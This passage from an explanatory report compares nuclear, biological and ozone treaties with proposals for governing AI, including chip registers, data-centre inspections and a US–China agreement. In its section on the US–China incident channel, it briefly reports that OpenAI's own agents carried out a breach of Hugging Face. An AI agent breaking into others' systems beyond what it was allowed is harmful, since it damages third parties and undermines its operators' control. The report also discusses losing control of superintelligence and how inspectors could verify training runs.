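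Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A country that refuses a closed model can therefore expect its citizens to have access to a downloadable model of similar general ability about four months later. Suppose the refused model would have caused €1 billion of damage a month in that country. Even a permanent ban would prevent only about €4 billion of damage. If the model was on sale for three months while officials decided, the ban would prevent only about €1 billion. The Commission took more than three months to go from its first questions to planning a formal investigation.

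Four months is an average for general ability, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular skill such as designing a virus. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers. This keeps some people from running them, but not a criminal group that can rent the machines. The gap also depends on a small number of developers, many of them Chinese, continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, a national refusal could remain effective for much longer.

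A four-month delay can still be valuable, since hospitals and software companies could use the time to repair flaws that the refused model had found, as Anthropic's partners did when they got early access to Mythos Preview. A refusal is much less useful against a danger that has no remedy, because the country would be no better prepared after four months.

### Will companies follow the strictest rules everywhere?

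A large market's rules sometimes change products sold far beyond its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". If the EU sets a strict standard and a company can't easily make a separate version for Europe, it may be cheapest to follow the standard everywhere. When the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights, including the right to see and delete personal data, to its consumers worldwide.

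Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its upcoming models that handle both images and text, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. The main dispute was about training on Europeans' personal data, not the AI Act. Meta published the models that September as part of Llama 3.2, under a licence that gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use them, while the parameters were available for download almost everywhere else.

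Which of these happens probably depends on the type of rule. Suppose a model earns €10 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion from the EU. If meeting a European safety rule costs €300 million and maintaining a separate European version costs €500 million, the developer will sell the safer model everywhere. But if the rule delays the launch by a month, waiting everywhere costs more than €800 million, while waiting only in Europe costs about €170 million, so the developer will launch elsewhere first.

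A developer usually trains one model for all its customers, so a flaw that it finds and fixes to comply with EU rules is also fixed for users in the United States and India. Rules about how a company builds and tests a model are therefore more likely to have effects outside the EU than rules that make the company wait before releasing it. A waiting period would mostly delay Europeans' access, without protecting them from AI agents that run abroad.

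## International control of other dangers: nuclear material, biological weapons and the ozone layer

The EU can stop companies selling a dangerous AI model in Europe, but it can't stop people elsewhere from using one. Governments have used treaties to deal with some other dangers that cross borders. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors but leaves most punishment to the UN Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, doesn't rely on inspectors either, but scientists can detect cheating by measuring gases in the air, and members restrict trade with countries that don't join.

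### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946, ten months after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States offered to put nuclear energy under international control. The offer grew out of a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. The report concluded that a ban would not provide security if it relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods", as quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons*. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector who finds one still has to guess what its owner intends.

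*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented by the American delegate, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium itself, and license the harmless ones. Nobody would have to guess an enrichment plant's purpose, because any plant not run by the authority would be a violation. The authority would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise misuse. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, so he argued that punishment had to be fast and that no great power could be allowed to veto it.

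The two sides disagreed about who should give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, would have to open its territory and uranium deposits to foreigners. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first outlaw and destroy the bombs and agree on controls later. If the deal collapsed halfway, Baruch's order would leave the Americans with the only bombs and a good deal of information about Soviet resources. Gromyko's would leave them with no bombs and no assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

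In December 1946 ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed a report based on the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to the UMD Digital Archive's collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. They were already building a bomb, which they tested in August 1949. According to *The Manhattan Project*, two of the American government's scientific advisers had estimated that the United States and Britain had a head start of three or four years at most, which was about right. After the Soviet test, an international authority would have had to take weapons away from two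 rivals.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The NPT, opened for signature in 1968, is much less ambitious and leaves nuclear plants under national control. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check its nuclear material. In return, these countries get help with civilian nuclear technology. Many of them complain that the five have done little about disarmament, but almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, so they did not break the treaty when they built bombs.

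The checks are called safeguards. A country declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and the operators keep accounts of every movement. For each plant, inspectors then work out

opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

The result should be zero, and any remainder is called "material unaccounted for". In practice there is always some, because nobody can measure radioactive liquids and powders perfectly. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for one bomb, so it could be hard to tell from the accounts whether the plant had made a measurement error or someone had stolen enough plutonium for ten bombs.

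Inspectors therefore check more than the accounts. They seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras where material could leave the plant. They also take their own samples and visit regularly, sometimes at short notice. For the material most easily used in a weapon, they aim to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within about a month.

Inspectors can't shut anything down. If a country doesn't explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's 35-government board can declare it in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this, and those five are the countries the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

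### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

For two decades, safeguards mostly covered what countries chose to declare. In the 1980s Iraq, an NPT member, took advantage of this by secretly working on enrichment, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them much wider access.

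The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it also reports its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries apply the protocol, but it is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can decline it.

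In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. After a decade of threats and bargaining, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced the following month that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea before 2006, and North Korea tested a bomb in October of that year. Better inspection would have made little difference, because other governments already knew about the undeclared plutonium and could not agree on what to do.

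Iran is still a member. The IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions, suspended them under a 2015 deal that limited Iran's enrichment, and reimposed them in 2025, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in. The inspectors have still not seen the plant.

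The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to what the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) presents as the text of an IAEA report. A deal to resume inspections lasted from September to November 2025. Another war began in February 2026. In June, Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, but five months later inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant.

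Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA counts 25 kg of the isotope as enough for a weapon, so Iran could have made about ten bombs by enriching the uranium further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the enriched uranium remains at one site but doesn't know how much has survived in total.

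The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA reported in November that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no material from peaceful use, which doesn't prove that Iran has diverted any.

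Western governments and Iran disagree about whether an attack excuses a country from inspection. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement in November that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA must condemn the strikes before it can demand access to the sites (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Iranian members of parliament have registered bills to leave the NPT and say they could pass them quickly if the country's leaders decided to withdraw (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, 2026).

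The inspectors did their job in Iran. They found the traces, asked about them for years and reported that the answers were inadequate. Bombing then destroyed or badly damaged the three main enrichment plants, but it also meant the agency no longer knew where the uranium was. It is too early to say whether damaging the plants was worth losing track of the uranium. Other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors won't protect them from attack, which would make the next country harder to inspect.

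### Inspectors or alliances?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

The NPT doesn't account for the whole difference. Kennedy's forecast may have been too gloomy, and a country that never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by signing. Many of the countries best able to build one, including Japan and West Germany, were also under American protection. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that countries with such guarantees were less likely to seek weapons of their own. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s,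 when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States threatened to reconsider its whole relationship with South Korea, which ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium.

But alliances don't explain everything. Argentina and Brazil, neighbours with suspicious nuclear programmes and no American nuclear guarantee, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's plants. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that countries less interested in nuclear weapons are more likely to join the NPT, and still found that members were less likely to pursue them. However, no statistical method can fully measure what a government secretly wanted. Alliances and inspections probably strengthen each other, because an ally's protection gives a country a reason to do without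 the bomb, and inspectors assure its neighbours that it isn't building one.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 190 member states, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, but the convention has no real means of verification, according to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*. The lack of verification seemed tolerable in 1972 partly because President Nixon had already ended the American programme. He thought the weapons had little military value, so he had little to lose if others cheated.

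The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention but expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. From the early 1970s, a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory but had no right to inspect it. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the wider weapons programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory during the day. Other governments therefore waited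 at least ten years, and relied mainly on a defector, for good evidence of one of the largest known violations of any arms treaty.

Inspectors might not have found it much sooner. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can sterilise it quickly. Counting stocks doesn't work either, because germs multiply. With enough food, one bacterium that divides every half hour would have 2⁴⁸ descendants after a day, or about 280 trillion. An inspector who counted every vial in a freezer would learn very little about how much the laboratory could produce by the end of the week.

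From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and admit visitors, and would have allowed investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed that year. The doubt about catching cheats was reasonable, but even imperfect visits would have forced a cheating government to keep up a cover story and given its scientists more chances to make mistakes.

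Governments tried again in 2023, when a working group set aside ten of its 60 days for compliance and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. The group failed to agree on a final report in December 2025 (CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025)) and scheduled a tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026. NTI's *Risky Business* describes continued disagreement over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. Some members want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse risky exports.

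Few countries have been caught using biological weapons since 1972, and no country openly claims to have any. The Biological Weapons Convention may have helped to make these weapons disreputable, but it has no inspections, so nobody knows how many members comply.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required industrial countries to stop making almost all CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

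The incentives to protect the ozone layer were unusually good. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would have paid the same and still received benefits of $1,373 billion. A large country therefore did better by protecting the ozone layer even if nobody followed, unlike the two AI companies in the example, which each did better by going fast whatever the other did. The estimates are rough because they run far into the future and put a value on every life saved, but the costs could have been many times higher without changing the conclusion.

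Smaller and poorer countries had less reason to act. Negotiators gave them two:

- Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later to stop exporting to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.
- A fund, set up in 1990, paid developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It has since spent billions of dollars. China and India had refused to sign in 1987, but joined in 1991 and 1992.

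The trade restrictions became more powerful as membership grew. Suppose a country saves $30 million a year by staying outside but loses $1 million a year for each member that won't trade with it. It would stay out if there were 20 members but join if there were 40, and its joining would make staying out more expensive for the countries still outside. To make sure the protocol started with enough members to matter, the negotiators allowed it to take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Every UN member state has now joined.

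Industry could also accept the rules. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had resisted regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making them and expected to sell substitutes instead. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to cut their use as well.

Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. A UN scientific assessment published in 2023 projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

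### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

Since 2006, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. But Stephen Montzka and colleagues, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), found that its concentration in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making it again, most likely in East Asia.

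The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the chemical because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

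The case shows that outsiders can detect a violation without entering the country responsible, and that exposure can be enough to end it when the government loses little by stopping it. China's leaders had little reason to defend a few foam makers who were breaking Chinese law. But the first paper appeared about six years after the increase, and scientists could identify the source only because they happened to have stations downwind, which much of the world lacks.

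### Conditions for a treaty that works

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect the activity | Usually, if inspectors have access | Rarely | Yes, but slowly |
| There are few producers | Yes, because enrichment plants are rare and expensive | No, because many laboratories have the equipment | Yes |
| Staying outside is costly | Partly: many suppliers won't sell nuclear technology | Hardly | Yes, because members restrict trade |
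| Members can bear the cost of complying | Yes, for countries that feel safe | Yes, for countries that don't want the weapons | Yes, thanks to substitutes and the fund |
| Great powers agree | On the rules, but often not on punishment | On the ban, but not on verification | Yes |

The Montreal Protocol met all five conditions, so its success can't show which of them mattered most. The failures are more informative. The Baruch Plan dealt well with detection, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it. Both agreed, at least on paper, to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no way to detect a huge violation. In North Korea, inspectors did detect a violation, but nobody stopped it.

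Vetoes weaken a penalty just as poor detection does. Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating. If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of catching it and punishment always follows, a penalty above 12.5 will deter it. If the chance of detection stays the same but vetoes block three out of four punishments, the penalty has to exceed 50. With certain punishment but only a 5 per cent chance of detection, it has to exceed 200. Under the Montreal Protocol, each member applies the trade restrictions at its own border, so no great power can veto them. But trade restrictions deter only governments that care about trade, and North Korea accepted severe sanctions to keep its bombs.

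Reducing the gain from cheating works in every case. If a substitute cuts the gain from 10 to 1, all three penalties can be ten times smaller. DuPont and its competitors could provide one for CFCs. For a government that fears attack, the closest substitute for the bomb is a powerful ally's promise of protection, which inspectors cannot offer.

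## Proposals for an international AI authority

There is no treaty on AI like the treaties on nuclear weapons or the ozone layer. In early December 2026, no global body could inspect an AI developer uninvited or take a model off the market. That had not changed since October, although the United States and China had begun to discuss the risks more seriously.

### Where governments discuss AI now

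The UN General Assembly set up two forums on AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who review the research and write an annual report that may not prescribe policy. The other is a dialogue between governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

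National testing institutes, including CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, compare methods and run joint tests through a network that nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The network can help governments agree on what a test result means, but it has no authority over developers.

The United States and China have also talked directly, with mixed results. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Later that year, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out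 of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

In September President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. It isn't clear whether officials also held a separate session or the leaders' meeting replaced it.

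The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has separately said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

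The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but neither government has said publicly who will staff it or what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach supports his point. OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had carried out the attack, so if they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing in time. Chinese officials might have taken the intrusion for an American attack.

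### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. It would set minimum standards for national rules on civilian AI and check whether each country had adopted and enforced such rules. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that didn't apply them would risk losing its own.

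Aviation already works somewhat like this. In 2015 the International Civil Aviation Organization found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines and issued a warning. It couldn't ground the airlines itself, but Japan, South Korea and China stopped them from adding flights, and Thailand reformed its regulator. The organisation lifted the warning in 2017.

Voting rules would make a large difference. The aviation body's council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and is another of the proposal's models, decides by consensus. Consensus would let one large AI power keep the standards weak, but a two-thirds vote might produce standards that the same power ignored.

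Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban. They can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell whether a car was designed with the help of an uncertified model. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services sold across borders. The ban would put the most pressure on countries that need foreign markets and chips, and the least on the United States and China, whose AI matters most. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could move a dangerous project to its defence ministry.

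### Inspecting the largest projects

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for AI. An international authority would oversee projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would have more power than the IAEA and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they used their models.

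An AI inspectorate with the IAEA's voting rules could probably establish a violation but not punish one, because the United States and China could each veto a penalty in the Security Council.

AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors if they had to judge whether a model was safe. Nuclear inspectors check whether material is where it should be, and are not expected to judge whether a reactor's design is wise. AI inspectors, like national regulators, would have no settled tests for safety, and governments would argue over every result. An inspectorate could avoid much of this by checking only physical facts, such as how many chips a developer has and how long they have been running.

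### Stopping progress towards superintelligence

Aaron Scher and three other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable AI until someone knows how to make it safe. People could keep using today's models.

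The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Illinois law, and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, while 1,000 would need a month. The low limit on unmonitored chips therefore gives inspectors plenty of time to notice an illegal run.

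The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient or cheating easier to hide. If a country persisted, members could go beyond sanctions to sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military attack, even if it had not signed. The authors concede that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

| | Certification | Inspectorate | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
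| Who decides | Member countries set the standards | A board of governments, if it copied the IAEA | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What inspectors check | National laws and how well each country enforces them | The largest data centres, training runs and models | Nearly all groups of advanced chips, and some research |
| What happens to a violator | It loses its certificate, then access to markets and chips | The board refers it to the Security Council | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
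| What happens to a non-member | The same as to an uncertified country | It breaks no rule, but suppliers may refuse it chips | The same as to a violator |

### How inspectors could check chips and data centres

The second and third designs depend on the fact that training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips. A few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, make almost all of them. Inspectors could track the chips in four steps.

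1. **Register the chips.** Manufacturers would give each chip an identity number, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them exactly and any missing chip needs an explanation. Governments could start a register now, but they would have to find millions of chips that are already in use.
2. **Visit the sites.** Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the register. They can also ask a chip to answer a coded message and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four thousandths is at most 400 km away. Someone could slow the reply to hide a chip, but couldn't make it arrive early. Visits need no new technology, and location checks are coming into use.
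3. **Look for undeclared sites.** With its share of cooling and other equipment, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which shows up in electricity records and satellite images. A site with 1,000 needs 1.4 megawatts and looks much like a factory.
4. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors must tell a banned training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. This step is mostly still research.

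In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a method for the fourth step. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would repeat short parts of those runs to check whether the fingerprints matched.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a banned run, inspectors who picked 300 chips at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing all 1,000.

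But the method works only if the developer can't tamper with the chips' records. It also requires a way to repeat part of a training run without revealing valuable secrets to inspectors from a rival country. Reinforcement learning has made it harder for inspectors to distinguish training a model from serving customers, because a model in training now spends much of its time producing answers.

### The Megaspeed affair

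US export controls are a rough test of how well anyone can track chips today. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and American investigators suspect some of them went to China.

According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them controlled technology and will probably not get one.

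No court or agency has publicly found that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Commerce's filing refers to a "significant risk" that the listed companies were "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says its subsidiary on the list never diverted chips. Singapore is still running its own investigation, according to Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026).

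Testimony to the Senate on 3 December by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, matters for verification. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). He had earlier denied that chips were being diverted to China.

After about two years, a powerful government with a cooperative supplier had published no finding on where one company's chips had gone. This is strong evidence that nobody has a reliable register of chips, but weaker evidence that a register would fail, because the law had not required owners to report where their chips were. Lau and colleagues note that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips.

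Knowing a chip's location would not be enough, though. The Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting foreign data centres and only 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A rented chip can be in its registered location while a developer in another country uses it to train a model. Commerce issued a rule on 16 November to restrict such rentals. To cover rentals, a treaty's register would have to record a chip's user as well as its owner.

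### Does AI meet the conditions for a successful treaty?

Outsiders can probably detect the largest training runs, because these need so much hardware and electricity. Small runs, stolen copies of a model and dangerous internal tests would be much harder to detect. Monitoring AI is therefore like monitoring nuclear weapons while a developer is training a frontier model, but like monitoring biological weapons once the model exists and anyone can copy it.

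Few companies make chips, but the number of important ones is growing. Alibaba is training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. Even so, every improvement in Chinese chips makes it harder for the United States and its allies to track AI without China's help, and gives them more reason to want China's factories in the register.

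Staying outside a treaty would hurt most countries if members refused to sell them chips or AI services. China would lose less because it makes its own. Cutting off the United States would harm almost every other country, so trade restrictions work best once both countries have joined.

Countries would have to give up much more under some designs than others. A country can regulate its developers at moderate expense, but a halt would mean giving up what many governments expect to be the most valuable technology of the century. Unlike CFCs, for which DuPont could sell a substitute, superintelligence has no obvious replacement, although specialised AI tools might provide part of the benefit.

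A government's willingness to halt depends largely on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence would be. Suppose it expects to gain 10 by building superintelligence safely and to lose 100 if it loses control. If it puts the chance of losing control above one in 11, it should hold back even if nobody else does. A halt then starts to look more like the Montreal Protocol than like the race between companies A and B. But if a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, the government faces much of the danger whatever it does, so its own restraint achieves less. Governments that agree about the risk could still race because they don't trust one another.

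The United States and China have not agreed on limits for AI. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Bessent has said much the same. Two weeks later, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain". Beijing could see a chip register as the same export controls under another name unless it also covered American data centres.

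### Starting with two countries

Mint reports the common objection that the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to sustain a pause. Supporters of a treaty can answer that this is a reason to begin with those two countries, since they have most of the frontier developers and could reach an agreement without waiting for the rest of the UN.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is an encouraging precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had argued about nuclear tests for years, but after the Cuban missile crisis they agreed on the text in less than two weeks. More than 100 other countries later joined. However, the negotiators were quick partly because they left out underground tests, since they could not agree on inspections for them. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

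A similar AI agreement could begin with what each side can already check, such as the number and size of large data centres, and add inspections of workloads when the technology is ready. It would avoid the Security Council's veto, because each country could punish cheating by resuming its own work. That threat is useful only if inspectors find cheating quickly. If a secret project needs a year to produce a decisive lead, the other country can still respond if inspectors find it after two months, but not after two years.

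Both countries would also need allies. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Other countries would have to live with rules they did not help write. A lasting agreement would therefore need to give them a say later, and perhaps access to useful AI in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with nuclear power.

### Secret projects and cheaper training

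A secret AI project needs chips, electricity and skilled people, and any of these might reveal it. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would both look for such projects, and protecting whistleblowers would help to expose them. But the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years, and an AI project could be much smaller.

Better training methods would reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ operations today, and a treaty caps training at 10²⁴. If the computation needed for the same ability halves every year, a dangerous model will fit under the cap in about 6.6 years. If it halves every eight months, that will take about 4.4 years. Inspectors could lower the cap, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary university laboratories.

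This is why Scher and his co-authors would restrict research as well. Their logic is sound, but a ban on ideas is much harder to verify than a ban on large data centres. Officials would have to decide which papers scientists may publish, and perhaps read their messages. A less ambitious treaty would rely on the cap alone, which would give researchers only a few years that they could use to make AI safer. Governments may find a temporary halt easier to accept, but when it ended they would need either a solution or another treaty.

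### The danger of a monopoly

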